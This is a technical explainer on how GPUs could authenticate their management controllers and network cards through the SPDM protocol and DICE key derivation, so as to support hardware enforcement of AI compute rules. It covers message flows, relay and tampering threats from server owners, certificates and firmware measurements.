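# Mutual Attestation Between GPUs and Their Management Controllers Using SPDM and DICE

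## Why a GPU might be made to check its management controller

In mutual attestation, a GPU and its management controller each prove to the other what they are and what firmware (the low-level code stored on a device that makes it work) they run. GPUs, or graphics processing units, do most of the computing behind modern AI. Data centres mount them in servers alongside smaller computers that monitor and manage the machine. The main one is the baseboard management controller (BMC), which works independently of the server's main processor. Today, only the GPU normally has to supply this proof, at the BMC's request.

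Interest in having GPUs check their management controllers comes from proposals to enforce rules on AI development through hardware. For instance, a treaty might limit the size of training runs, and a device in each data centre would have to enforce the limit. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a small auditable processor that monitors an AI chip's workload and can restrict the chip. Building the processor into the chip would give the best security. But they estimate that changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would stay useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. It would be quicker to put the processor in a replaceable part that servers already have, such as the BMC or the network card.

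However, a rule in the BMC or network card applies to a GPU only while the GPU is connected to that component. An owner can avoid the rule by fitting a different BMC or moving the GPUs to another board. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that retrofitted hardware may be easier for an attacker to separate from the AI chip than built-in hardware, and they suggest a tamper-resistant enclosure as a defence.

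The peer check is instead built into the GPU, which allows full operation only after an accepted peer (an approved BMC, network card or data processing unit) has proved its identity and what firmware it is running. Without that proof, the GPU runs slowly or not at all, so an owner gains little by separating it from the peer.

A data processing unit, or DPU, is a network card with its own processors and operating system.

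*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes enforcement built into chips as largely theoretical, and *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that most such mechanisms are still policy proposals rather than designs an engineer could build. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a detailed alternative that would spread thousands of redundant security blocks through the chip. An owner would find these very hard to remove, but such a chip would take years to design and longer to replace those already in use.

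Those older chips are the main reason to consider components outside the GPU. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that chips already in circulation, including some that predate any form of attestation, will stay in use through a long transition. Measures outside the chip might cover those without their own security features, though Koopmanschap and Barten call it an open question whether they would cover every case. A peer check covers fewer chips because the GPU has to verify the BMC's signature, and a better BMC doesn't help if the GPU can't do this.

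### An eight-GPU server

NVIDIA's DGX B300, a good example of these machines, has a GPU tray and a motherboard tray. The GPU tray holds eight GPUs and two NVSwitch chips, which connect the GPUs to one another at high speed. It also holds eight ConnectX-8 network cards, each capable of up to 800 gigabits per second, which link the server's GPUs to those in other servers. The cards connect directly to the GPUs over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard link between a computer's components. The motherboard tray holds two ordinary processors (CPUs), the BMC and two BlueField-3 DPUs, which handle storage and management traffic.

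The BMC has its own network port, through which administrators can read sensors, open a remote console and switch the server on or off, according to NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)*. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* describes how they also use the BMC to install firmware on the GPU tray and cap power (Redfish is a standard web interface for managing servers). The BMC therefore already has considerable control over the GPUs, but it acts for whoever holds the administrator's password, normally the owner. It could enforce a rule against the owner only if the owner could not control its firmware.

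Another controller usually sits between the BMC and the GPUs. *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces* (Blocker, Bodner and colleagues), a specification for the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes server designs, requires every multi-GPU board to have its own management controller. The server's BMC communicates with this controller over a network connection and uses simple low-speed wiring for frequent temperature and power readings. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists such a controller, labelled HMC, among the parts of the GPU tray in an earlier model. "Management controller" can therefore mean either the BMC or the HMC. If an owner removes the whole GPU tray, the HMC goes with it and the BMC stays behind, so only a check on the BMC would detect the move.

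GPUs could also require an approved network card. In the older DGX H100, NVIDIA placed the network cards on a separate board between the CPUs and the GPU tray, so a tray moved to a foreign chassis would fail the check. In the B300, the cards move with the GPU tray, so the check might not detect the move.

The best enforcement point also depends on what each component can observe. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card. Traffic between servers passes through it, so it is well placed to monitor training runs that span many machines, and it can read GPU memory directly. But large cloud companies have their own network hardware and protocols, which would be costly to replace. The BMC is easier to change because in the B300 it sits on a replaceable module, and the GPUs' speed does not depend on it. It also has access to power readings. However, it is off the main data path, so attackers may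 be able to feed it false data more easily.

A peer check would not fix that last weakness, since a BMC with approved firmware can still receive false readings. It would help more with a limit built into the network card. The NVSwitch chips let eight GPUs work together without a network card, so such a limit has no effect on jobs that fit inside one server unless a peer check prevents the GPUs from running without the card.

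A DPU could control access to stored data and management commands, but most of the training traffic would bypass it. In NVIDIA's recommended configuration for servers with the B300 board, one DPU handles traffic entering and leaving the cluster, while the eight network cards carry traffic between GPUs. A DPU is also complicated to approve. NVIDIA's *Power Capping* shows that a BlueField-3 has its own BMC, which adds another set of firmware. On the DGX B200, according to NVIDIA's *Core Components*, the BlueField-3 cards run in a mode that makes them serve as network cards.

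### How a device proves itself

All of this depends on a root of trust, which is the hardware and unchangeable code that must behave correctly for the rest of a device's security to work. In the DGX B300, the BMC and the code that starts the CPUs both have a separate root of trust outside the BMC chip. Secure boot builds on the root of trust by checking the manufacturer's signature on the firmware when the device starts and blocking anything unsigned. Rollback protection adds a minimum version number, which prevents an owner from reinstalling an old release that has a valid signature but a known flaw.

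Keys and version limits need storage that the owner cannot rewrite. Chips often keep them in fuses, which are bits that can be changed only once. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) concludes from NVIDIA's patents that the company burns a unique identity key into each GPU's fuses during manufacture. A version limit in ordinary management software is much weaker. For example, the B300's update service normally installs only firmware newer than the current version, but an administrator can override this with a single setting.

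In attestation, a device gives signed proof of its identity and the firmware it is running. Gu and colleagues explain that secure boot alone is insufficient because a valid signature shows only that the firmware came from the manufacturer. The firmware may have a vulnerability, or the manufacturer may have withdrawn it, and anyone who controls the host can change the GPU's security settings without changing its firmware. The GPU therefore produces a signed report with its identity, current settings and measurements, which are hashes (short digital fingerprints) of its firmware. A verifier compares each measurement with the hash it expects, called the reference value. SPDM, an industry standard, defines the messages for such exchanges, and many devices derive their keys using a method called DICE.

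A verifier also needs a trust anchor, the public key or certificate it starts from when authenticating another device. Today a customer or data-centre operator can choose the anchor for checking a GPU. In a peer check the GPU is the verifier, so whoever writes the anchor into the GPU decides which peers it will accept. The scheme fails if the owner can replace that anchor.

### Identity, firmware and permission

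Before it runs at full speed, a GPU could require its management controller to prove its identity, show that it is running acceptable firmware, or authorize the GPU to run.

A BMC proves its identity with a certificate that leads back to the trust anchor and a signature that only the holder of the matching secret key could make. This can establish that the BMC is genuine and of an approved type, but not that its firmware is safe, because a genuine BMC may be running an old version from before the rule existed. It also does not show that the BMC is the one that came with the server, unless the manufacturer has bound the GPU to one particular peer, a step known as pairing. Without pairing, any BMC of the approved type would pass this check, including one bought second-hand.

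Proof of firmware consists of signed measurements, and it is worthless without proof of identity. The approved hashes are unlikely to stay secret, so any device could send the right one, and a genuine key therefore has to sign the measurements. Even with a valid signature, approved firmware does not mean that the GPUs have permission to run. The controller might still be waiting for a licence, or it might have received an order to stop the GPUs.

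Permission takes the form of a licence, usually one that expires. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes offline licensing, in which the chip counts its own computations and stops, or slows down severely, once it has used up the licensed amount. A regulator could halt AI development by declining to renew licences. Petrie and Aarne propose that each licence specify a minimum firmware version, so that owners must install the latest rules to keep their chips running. An owner could still ignore a new rule until the current licence expired, which would take up to three months if licences lasted three months.

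A licence works whichever device delivers it, as long as the regulator's signature is valid, so a GPU can't use it to verify the peer. Petrie and Aarne point out that a licence could arrive by any channel, even in a data centre with no internet connection. A regulator who only wants the power to stop GPUs could therefore use licences and skip checking the peer's identity and firmware. That check is worthwhile when the peer itself does something useful, such as monitoring network traffic, and the regulator wants to be sure that it is present and doing its job.

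### The owner as adversary

A peer check has to work when the attacker is the server's owner, whereas server security usually protects the owner from outsiders. The owner has physical access to the machine and as much time as they like, and can replace the BMC, tap the wiring or move GPUs to other boards. They can also attempt a relay, in which they pass the GPU's challenge to a genuine peer elsewhere and return that peer's answer.

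How far an owner will go to tamper with a GPU depends on whether they mind getting caught. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to escape detection, from overt ones, who break the rules openly. A company under domestic regulation is a covert adversary. It would probably tell only a few trusted employees and tamper with a small number of devices, which it could report as lost if an inspector asked for them. Their example of corporate cheating is Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which involved dozens of employees. A state secretly cheating on a treaty might assign hundreds of specialists. A state that openly abandons the treaty could deploy thousands. Inspections and tamper-evident seals would no longer deter it, because it has no reason to hide the damage, so only the hardware itself could stop it.

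Against any of these owners, the effort needed to defeat the check on each GPU matters more than whether someone can defeat it once. An owner who wants to escape a limit on large-scale training might have to modify thousands or even millions of chips, as Petrie and Aarne observe, whereas a thief who wants a model's weights may need to compromise only one device. A peer check that forces hours of skilled work on every GPU could therefore be a strong deterrent even if it is breakable. The check would deter very little if an owner could relay the challenges from a whole hall of GPUs to one genuine peer.

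Confidential computing assumes a similar attacker but has a very different goal. It uses hardware features to protect a customer's data on a rented machine from the company that runs the machine. Linux kernel documentation describes the new attacker this introduces as "a potentially misbehaving host". MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from an American research organisation, lists the possible attackers as malicious insiders at the cloud provider, neighbouring customers and insiders at the customer's own firm. For NVIDIA's version, Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who may have physical access to the GPU, can change its settings through the BMC and can load new firmware onto it.

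This attacker wants to read or alter the customer's data. The threat model leaves out denial of service, so stopping the GPU does not count as a breach. Gu and colleagues note that an attacker can physically remove the GPU, but they class this as denial of service. Bertani et al., in *Confidential Computing*, compare the CPU protections from Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM and find that all four also leave denial of service against the customer's virtual machine out of scope. One contributor to a Linux mailing list defended this, arguing that a cloud provider who controls resources must be able to withhold them. Bilbao, writing from AMD, answered that availability guarantees might still be worth having one day.

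A peer check deliberately denies service to the GPU's owner. The owner wants the GPU to compute, and the check succeeds when an unapproved arrangement leaves it idle or slow. This reverses some assumptions of confidential computing, which treats the BMC as one of the attacker's tools. In a peer check, the GPU would have to trust the BMC. Confidential computing also lets a customer who receives a bad attestation report decline to send data, whereas in a peer check the device that makes the decision sits in the attacker's own building.

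Physical attacks also deserve more weight. NVIDIA's threat model excludes opening the GPU package and probing the connections inside, which Gu and colleagues say NVIDIA considers highly impractical. That may be a fair assumption for an attacker who wants one customer's data. It is less safe for a state that owns a hundred thousand restricted GPUs, because the state could destroy a few in a laboratory and use what it learned on the rest.

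The denial of service can also affect honest owners. NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* tells H100 administrators to activate new BMC firmware by resetting only the BMC, without restarting the server. The BMC would be temporarily unavailable during that routine reset, so if the GPUs had to check it, their designers would have to decide how long eight GPUs may keep working without it.

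## How two devices authenticate each other under SPDM

DMTF, an industry association that writes standards for managing computers, published the first version of SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) in December 2019. Each exchange has a requester, which starts it and sends the requests, and a responder, which answers them. When a BMC checks a GPU, the BMC is the requester and the GPU is the responder.

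DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) gives a GPU two ways to authenticate its BMC. The GPU can remain the responder and require the BMC to authenticate itself as well, or it can become a requester and query the BMC directly. Both options reuse the messages of the ordinary check, in which the BMC authenticates the GPU.

### The ordinary check, message by message

The BMC begins with GET_VERSION, and the GPU replies with the SPDM versions it supports. The BMC picks one that both devices support, normally the newest. GET_VERSION also makes the GPU discard the state of its earlier exchanges with that BMC and end any open sessions.

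Next, the two devices use GET_CAPABILITIES to exchange flags, each of which declares support for an optional feature. The BMC then sends NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS with a list of the cryptographic algorithms it supports, and the GPU selects one of each type. If the BMC supports the hash functions SHA-384 and SHA3-384, and the GPU supports SHA-256 and SHA-384, the GPU selects SHA-384. Every SPDM device must support these three opening messages, but the authentication messages are all optional.

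The BMC can now ask for the GPU's certificates. A device stores these in chains that lead from a root certificate, the trust anchor, down to a leaf certificate containing the public key used to authenticate the device. Chains can be long, so the BMC first sends GET_DIGESTS and receives a hash of each one. If a hash matches a chain the BMC has already stored, it can skip downloading that chain. Otherwise it fetches the chain with GET_CERTIFICATE and checks it against the root. This does not yet authenticate the GPU, because certificates are not secret and any device could send a copy.

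The proof comes with CHALLENGE, which contains a nonce, a random 256-bit number that the BMC uses only once. The GPU replies with the hash of its certificate chain, a nonce of its own and a signature. It can also include a summary hash of its firmware measurements. The signature covers the transcript, which consists of the messages so far, joined end to end:

signature = Sign(leaf private key, Hash(negotiation ‖ certificate messages ‖ challenge ‖ reply))

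Here ‖ means "followed by", and the reply excludes its signature. The BMC builds the same transcript from the messages it sent and received, then checks the signature with the public key in the leaf certificate.

The BMC's nonce prevents an attacker from replaying an old GPU signature. The GPU's nonce prevents a malicious requester from dictating exactly what the GPU signs. Signing the transcript protects the unencrypted opening messages from tampering. If an attacker deleted the stronger algorithms from the BMC's list to force a weak choice, the two devices would have different transcripts and signature verification would fail.

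None of this stops a relay, since a relay delivers every message unaltered. SPDM's time limits help little either, because the responder declares its own limit for answers that need cryptography and can then ask for longer. The limit is 2ⁿ microseconds, so an n of 20 gives the responder about a second.

The BMC checks the GPU's firmware by sending GET_MEASUREMENTS. The GPU returns measurements, and can sign them if it has declared that ability. The signature covers the measurement messages and the opening negotiation, and fresh nonces again prevent replay. Some devices cannot sign their measurements, and unsigned measurements are useless outside a protected session.

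A separate flag shows whether the device recomputes its measurements for each request. If the flag is not set, the device may return measurements from its last reset, in which case the reported hashes would not reflect any changes an attacker had since made to the firmware in memory.

Finally, the devices can open a secure session, in which they encrypt or authenticate their messages with shared keys. DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025) sets out the steps for ML-KEM, a key-exchange method designed to resist quantum computers:

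1. The BMC generates a temporary key pair and sends the public half, ek, in a KEY_EXCHANGE message.
2. The GPU picks a random 32-byte value m and computes (K, c) = Encaps(ek, m). K is a shared secret, and c is a locked version of it that only the BMC can open. The GPU derives the session keys from K.
3. The GPU signs the transcript with its identity key. It also computes a message authentication code over the transcript, a checksum that requires the session keys. It sends both to the BMC along with c.
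4. The BMC verifies the signature, recovers K = Decaps(dk, c) with the private half of its temporary key, derives the same session keys and verifies the code.
5. The BMC sends FINISH with its own authentication code. The GPU verifies the code and replies, which opens the session.

In this version, only the GPU has signed anything. The GPU shares keys with whichever device sent ek, but any device could have sent it.

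### Making the requester sign

DMTF uses "mutual authentication" to mean that the responder can also verify the requester. SPDM 1.1 introduced this in August 2020, and it has two forms.

In the older form of mutual authentication, each device challenges the other. After the GPU answers the BMC's challenge, it signals that it has its own. It then fetches the BMC's certificates and sends a nonce, and the BMC signs. This exchange creates no session keys, so the signatures prove only that each device took part at that moment. An owner could let a genuine BMC answer the challenge and then send later commands from a different device. DMTF deprecated this form in version 1.2, released in December 2021, so a new design should not depend on it.

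The newer form builds the check into the key exchange. In its reply to KEY_EXCHANGE, the GPU requires the BMC to authenticate itself. The BMC must sign the transcript before it sends FINISH, and the GPU verifies that signature before it opens the session. The transcript includes the GPU's fresh value c, so a signature from an earlier session would not match. It also includes ek, which ties the BMC's identity to the session keys. The GPU can therefore attribute every later message under those keys to the BMC that signed.

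The GPU can enforce its demand that the BMC authenticate itself only by refusing the session. SPDM does not specify what else a device should do when authentication fails, and a BMC that never opens a session never receives that demand. A peer check therefore needs a rule in the GPU that treats the absence of a session as a failed authentication.

### Encapsulated requests

The GPU needs the BMC's certificate to verify the BMC's signature, but the GPU is the responder, and a responder normally cannot send requests. Some links also allow only the requester to start a message. SPDM handles both problems with encapsulated requests, which the responder sends inside its replies.

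The BMC sends GET_ENCAPSULATED_REQUEST to let the GPU make a request. The GPU replies with ENCAPSULATED_REQUEST, which might contain GET_CERTIFICATE. In that case, the BMC sends its certificate chain in DELIVER_ENCAPSULATED_RESPONSE messages, each of which the GPU acknowledges, until the GPU has the whole chain. For each encapsulated request, the BMC must follow the rules for a responder and the GPU must follow the rules for a requester.

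Both devices have to declare support in advance by setting MUT_AUTH_CAP for mutual authentication, ENCAP_CAP for encapsulated requests, KEY_EX_CAP for key exchange, and a flag for encrypted or authenticated messages. As the requester, the BMC also sets CERT_CAP to indicate that it can answer GET_DIGESTS and GET_CERTIFICATE. The devices negotiate the BMC's signature algorithm separately from the GPU's.

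The requester's flags indicate which requests DMTF expects it to be able to answer. They cover certificates and their digests, the deprecated challenge, and GET_ENDPOINT_INFO, which retrieves identifying information about a device. A requester can also declare that it sends event notices. Responders also use encapsulation to renew session keys, which is why DMTF reversed an earlier decision to deprecate ENCAP_CAP.

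A responder has one flag to declare that it can supply firmware measurements and another to declare that they are fresh. The same bits are reserved in the requester's flags, and the devices choose a hash algorithm only for the responder's measurements. A GPU that stays the responder can therefore obtain the BMC's certificates but cannot count on obtaining the BMC's measurements.

The certificates may partly fill this gap. Since version 1.2, SPDM has supported alias certificates, which a device creates and signs with its permanent key. The device can derive the key pair for an alias certificate partly from a hash of its firmware, so that new firmware produces a new key. It can also identify the firmware in the certificate. If the BMC used such certificates, the GPU could learn from them which firmware the BMC had booted.

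But DMTF leaves the format of the firmware information to other standards bodies, and requesters have no flag to show that they use alias certificates, so the GPU would have to inspect the chain to recognise them. The GPU also couldn't detect changes made since the BMC last generated its certificates, and the BMC might generate them only at a reset.

A manufacturer could instead define its own message for requesting measurements. SPDM reserves a pair of messages for vendors to define, and a requester can declare that it supports large vendor-defined responses. This would work between products from one company, or from companies that had agreed on the format, but an ordinary SPDM device would not support the request.

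### Two routes for a GPU

In what we'll call route A, the peer opens a session and the GPU, as responder, requires mutual authentication. In route B, the GPU is the requester and the peer only has to respond. SPDM permits both because it assigns roles separately for each connection, and each device can be both requester and responder to the other at the same time.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
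| Requester | Peer | GPU |
| Responder | GPU | Peer |
| The peer must be able to | Open a session, answer encapsulated requests and sign as a requester | Supply certificates and signed measurements, and answer a challenge or key exchange |
| The GPU must be able to | Demand authentication, send encapsulated requests and verify the peer's signature | Start an exchange, verify signatures and compare measurements with reference values |
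| Evidence of the peer's firmware | Whatever its certificates contain | Measurements on request |
| Device that sets the heartbeat period | GPU | Peer |

Route A keeps the roles BMCs and GPUs already have. It also works over links on which the GPU can't start a message. However, it requires more of the peer, which needs a requester signing key and support for encapsulation. The GPU also has to wait for the peer to begin, and it may never receive proof of firmware in a form it can check.

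In Route B, any device that already answers attestation requests has most of what it needs to serve as the peer, and it doesn't have to identify the requester as a GPU. Most of the new work is on the GPU, which must implement the requester's half of the protocol and find the peer on a link that lets the GPU send the first message. The GPU must also store either reference values for the peer's firmware or a key for verifying an approved list.

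There is some precedent for giving one device both roles. In OpenPRoT's *SPDM*, part of a specification for root-of-trust firmware, a device acts as a requester to the devices below it and as a responder to those above. A GPU in route B would reverse this by acting as a requester to the device that manages it.

If a BMC continues to check the GPU in the ordinary way, route B adds a second connection. The link must keep the two connections separate, and each device must be able to send requests and replies independently. The connections may use different algorithms. They do not prove to either device that both are with the same peer, so the GPU could be checking a genuine BMC over one while a different device controls the GPU over the other.

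The GPU can reduce this problem by opening a session with the BMC in route B and accepting sensitive commands only inside it. The BMC signs the key exchange as the responder, so the GPU can identify it without mutual authentication. Once the session is open, the GPU can request measurements as often as needed, protected by the session keys. The BMC can also require mutual authentication, but this only identifies the GPU. Like the GPU in route A, the BMC has no standard way to request the other device's measurements. Full attestation in both directions therefore takes two connections.

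Route B is better for a regulator who wants to know that a network card is running approved monitoring firmware. Route A may be enough if the regulator mainly wants to stop owners from running GPUs without an approved type of peer.

### Heartbeats and the end of a session

A successful check shows that the peer was present when it signed. To find out whether the peer is still present, the GPU can repeat the check or require heartbeats, short messages that keep a session alive.

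The devices can exchange heartbeats only inside an open session, and only if both set HBEAT_CAP. The responder sets the period in seconds when it replies to the key exchange, and the requester sends the heartbeats. Each device ends the session if it receives no session traffic for twice the period. With a period of 30 seconds, a GPU would detect a missing peer after about a minute.

In route A, the GPU sets the heartbeat period and waits for the peer's heartbeats. In route B, the peer sets the period and could turn heartbeats off by choosing zero. The GPU would need to reject a period that is zero or too long, or rely on repeated challenges instead.

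A heartbeat makes a relay slightly harder to maintain, because the genuine peer elsewhere has to keep the session running for as long as the GPU works. The heartbeat proves only that a device still holds the session keys, so the GPU has to request new measurements to check whether the firmware has changed.

SPDM specifies what a responder must do if its measured firmware or settings change while it is running. Outside a session, it must stop answering normally until the requester sends a new GET_VERSION. Inside a session, it follows a policy that the requester chose when opening the session. In route B the GPU chooses the policy and can require the peer to end the session after an update. In route A the peer chooses, and the policy governs changes to the GPU's firmware. The updated device has to apply these rules itself, so they help more with legitimate updates than with malicious ones.

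A GET_VERSION message can also end a session abruptly, because it triggers a reset. In route A, an attacker who could imitate the BMC on an unprotected link might send this message repeatedly and prevent the GPU from keeping a session open. If the GPU slowed down after losing its session, an owner would gain nothing from this attack, but a saboteur might. The standard governs only the session, so the GPU's designers would have to decide how quickly losing it should affect performance.

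### Which peers to accept

Whichever route it uses, the GPU must check that the certificate it receives belongs to an accepted peer. A device can hold up to eight certificate chains for one signing algorithm, in numbered slots. Slot 0 is the default, and server builders or administrators can fill the others. An owner may therefore be able to install their own certificate on a BMC. This is harmless if the GPU accepts only chains that lead to its own trust anchor and the approved authority is careful about what it certifies.

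Certificates can also include labels for their purpose. DMTF defines one for authenticating as a requester and another for authenticating as a responder, and a certificate can include both. DMTF recommends that devices with mutual authentication include the appropriate label. A BMC's certificate should therefore have the requester label if the BMC is built for route A, and the responder label if it is built for route B.

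Letting a certificate expire is one way to withdraw approval, but it doesn't work in slot 0, where DMTF recommends that leaf certificates last until the end of the year 9999 so that they outlast the device. Certificates in the other slots can expire sooner, so a regulator could use one of those slots for an approval that the owner has to renew each year. The GPU would need a clock that the owner could not turn back.

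SPDM also provides two ways to pair a GPU with one particular peer. A manufacturer can store the peer's public key in the GPU while both are in a trusted place such as a factory. The GPU then needs no certificate chain, and in route A the PUB_KEY_ID_CAP flag indicates this arrangement. Alternatively, the manufacturer can give both devices the same secret, a pre-shared key. When they open a session, each proves to the other that it has the key.

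Storing the peer's public key on the GPU is safer than storing a pre-shared key. An attacker who extracts a pre-shared key can impersonate the peer, but a public key can only be used to verify signatures, not to make them. Both methods make it harder to replace a broken BMC, because someone with authority over the GPU has to enter the new key.

### What later versions add

The dates below come from DMTF's list of published versions, and the additions from its overview of features.

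| Version | First published | Main additions for a peer check |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | December 2019 | Authentication and measurements of a device |
| 1.1 | August 2020 | Mutual authentication and secure sessions |
| 1.2 | December 2021 | Alias certificates and certificate installation |
| 1.3 | June 2023 | Event notices, multiple keys, a log of measurements |
| 1.4 | May 2025 | Post-quantum algorithms and better management of certificate slots |

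The event notices in version 1.3 could save a GPU from repeatedly requesting the same information. One device subscribes to certain types of event, and the other sends a notice when one occurs, such as a change in its measurements. A device in either role can send notices, so this works in both routes, but only inside a session. A compromised peer could fail to send them.

Version 1.3 also lets a device use different keys for different tasks. A BMC could sign challenge responses with one key and measurements with another, which would limit the damage if an attacker obtained one of them. It could also reserve a key for authenticating itself to GPUs.

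The post-quantum algorithms in SPDM 1.4 matter because peer authentication might have to stay secure for the GPU's lifetime. Their signatures are much larger than those in common use today. An ECDSA P-384 signature takes 96 bytes, while an ML-DSA-87 signature takes 4,627 and the largest option in the standard takes 49,856. SPDM can split long messages, but a small controller still needs enough memory to process them.

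The two devices must also share a signature algorithm. SPDM 1.4 does not allow a signature that combines a traditional algorithm with a post-quantum one, so a GPU that can verify only ECDSA could not authenticate a peer that signs only with ML-DSA. A manufacturer that builds the verification code into unchangeable hardware would have to choose the algorithm years in advance.

### Permission as a separate question

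The checks described so far cover identity and firmware. DMTF published a separate specification for authorization, DSP0289, in December 2025. According to DMTF's *Now Available* (2025), it lets a device check whether a requester has permission to use protected functions. For instance, a genuine BMC might still lack permission to install new firmware on a GPU.

DMTF's *SPDM Authorization WIP90* (2024), a set of working slides, describes a draft design that uses separate keys for identity and authorization. The two devices first open an ordinary session with their usual keys. A protected message then carries an authorization tag, which the sender creates with a different key. The person or organisation that grants permission therefore doesn't have to be the BMC's manufacturer. The slides also describe a new session message format that is incompatible with the 1.x format, so both devices would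 need to support it.

In slides from shortly before the release, DMTF (2025) describes up to eight credential slots, each linked to a policy that lists what the credential can authorize, such as installing certificates or activating firmware. The manufacturer can fill the slots in a trusted environment, and the holder of an existing credential can authorize later additions.

A manufacturer might prevent a GPU's owner from removing the peer check by giving a regulator the only credential that can activate new GPU firmware. The owner could not then install a release that left out the check. The regulator's credential would have to be in place before the GPU was sold, and the GPU would need to block every other way of loading firmware.

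Authorization is less suited to replacing the peer check. It checks whether a requester may send a command, so it fits route A, where the peer is the requester. In route B the GPU is the requester, so authorization would test whether the GPU may command the peer. A manufacturer would probably also have to define its own command for "run at full speed", since DMTF's examples are management tasks. Like a licence, this permission does not show which firmware the BMC is running.

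SPDM became an international standard in February 2026, when ISO/IEC published DMTF's core specification and related documents together as ISO/IEC 25706, *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). Regulators and treaties now have a stable text to cite, but a citation alone would not ensure that two devices authenticate each other. Much of SPDM is optional, so a rule would also have to name the features it required and the role in which each device had to support them.

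A device can conform to SPDM without being able to open a session, send a heartbeat or verify another device. The standard also doesn't specify how manufacturers generate and install identity keys. DMTF strongly recommends a unique key for each device, but a peer with a poorly protected key could exchange the same messages as one with a well-protected key.

Manufacturers do leave out optional features. NVIDIA (2025) lists SPDM 1.1 and eight commands for attesting its network cards and DPUs. The commands cover negotiation, certificates, challenges and measurements, but not key exchange, encapsulated requests or heartbeats. A card with only those commands could respond to a GPU's requests in route B but could not take part in route A.

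## How management controllers and network cards prove their identity and firmware

SPDM specifies how devices exchange certificates and signatures, but not how they make their keys. Many devices use DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, which derives some of a device's keys from a hash of its firmware. A BMC could use these keys for alias certificates, which would let a GPU in route A identify the firmware the BMC had booted.

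### From one secret to a chain of keys

DICE comes from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry association that writes standards for security hardware. It starts with a unique device secret (UDS), a random value that differs in every device. In the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), the process runs each time the device resets:

1. DICE hashes the first code that will run after it, and can add the hardware's state and settings.
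2. It combines the UDS with this hash in a one-way function. The result is the compound device identifier (CDI).
3. It blocks all access to the UDS until the next reset and erases any copies from memory.
4. It starts the code it hashed and passes it the CDI.

The manufacturer can choose either of two formulas for the CDI:

CDI = H(UDS ‖ H(FMC))

CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))

H is a hash function and FMC is the first measured code. HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key, here the UDS, and it protects the UDS better than a plain hash does. With either formula, someone who knows the CDI and the code cannot work out the UDS.

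The CDI is itself a secret, so a device cannot send it to a verifier. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* shows how to turn these secrets into key pairs. Slightly simplified, for a device with a boot loader and main firmware, the derivation is:

device key pair = KeyPair(UDS)

CDI₁ = KDF(UDS, H(boot loader inputs))

boot key pair = KeyPair(CDI₁)

CDI₂ = KDF(CDI₁, H(main firmware inputs))

alias key pair = KeyPair(CDI₂)

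A key derivation function (KDF) makes a new secret from an old one and some other data. The inputs for each layer include a hash of its code, its settings, the authority whose signature secure boot accepts, and a byte that distinguishes normal operation from debugging or recovery.

The manufacturer certifies the device key in the factory. At every boot, DICE uses the device key to sign a certificate for the boot key, then destroys its copy of the device private key before any firmware runs. The boot loader uses the boot key to sign a certificate for the alias key, and must also protect its own secrets from the main firmware. The main firmware receives the alias key and a certificate chain that leads back to the manufacturer.

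All of this depends on keeping the UDS secret. Anyone who knows it can compute the keys for any firmware and impersonate the device. The Trusted Computing Group allows for manufacturing processes in which the manufacturer or even the owner knows the UDS, which would defeat a peer check. *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (Palmer, 2023), a set of requirements for the Open Compute Project, recommends that each device generate its own UDS so that it never leaves the chip. Manufacturers often prefer to generate the UDS outside the chip and inject it because this is faster. Palmer requires them to report which method they used, and a regulator could make self-generation a condition of approving a peer.

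### One changed byte

Suppose a BMC's main firmware reports each GPU's power use, and an owner manages to load a copy with one byte changed to turn this reporting off. At the next boot, DICE hashes the boot loader and gets the same result as before, so CDI₁ and the boot key are unchanged. The boot loader then hashes the main firmware and gets a completely different result because of the changed byte, so CDI₂ and the alias key change.

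The modified BMC can still produce a valid certificate chain, but its last certificate contains the new hash, which is not on the GPU's list of approved firmware. The BMC could send the old certificate instead, but it would then fail the GPU's challenge because it no longer has the matching private key.

| Key | Derived from | One byte changes in the main firmware | One byte changes in the boot loader |
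|---|---|---|---|
| Device key | UDS | Survives | Survives |
| Boot key | UDS and boot loader | Survives | Changes |
| Alias key | UDS, boot loader and main firmware | Changes | Changes |

A legitimate security patch changes the keys just as tampering does. This helps if an attacker has stolen the old alias key, because the patched device has a new one. However, the GPU needs the new hash before the administrator installs the patch, or it will reject an uncompromised BMC.

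Some devices derive their long-term identity from the first CDI, so changing the first layer of firmware gives them a new identity that needs a new certificate. Manufacturers can avoid this by putting the first measured code in read-only memory. Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust inside a chip, does this, according to a draft specification from the Open Compute Project.

Google defines a second secret for encrypting stored data. It depends on the signing authority and the operating mode but not on the code, so it stays the same through ordinary updates. A BMC paired with one GPU could use this secret to protect their shared key, so that a firmware update would not break the pairing.

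DICE does not detect changes to its own code. The Trusted Computing Group lets manufacturers update DICE through a secure process, and gives BMC vendors as an example of companies that might need to. Such an update normally leaves the CDI unchanged, because nothing measures DICE. A state that controlled a BMC manufacturer might therefore ship a version of DICE that misreports firmware but produces normal-looking certificates. A regulator worried about this could approve only peers whose DICE cannot be changed.

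### The firmware hash inside the certificate

Two BMCs with identical firmware have different secrets and therefore different alias keys, so a GPU can't recognise approved firmware from the key alone. The certificate must also include the firmware hash. Certificates in the common X.509 format can have extra fields, called extensions, each with a numeric label. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2024) defines extensions for evidence such as this hash.

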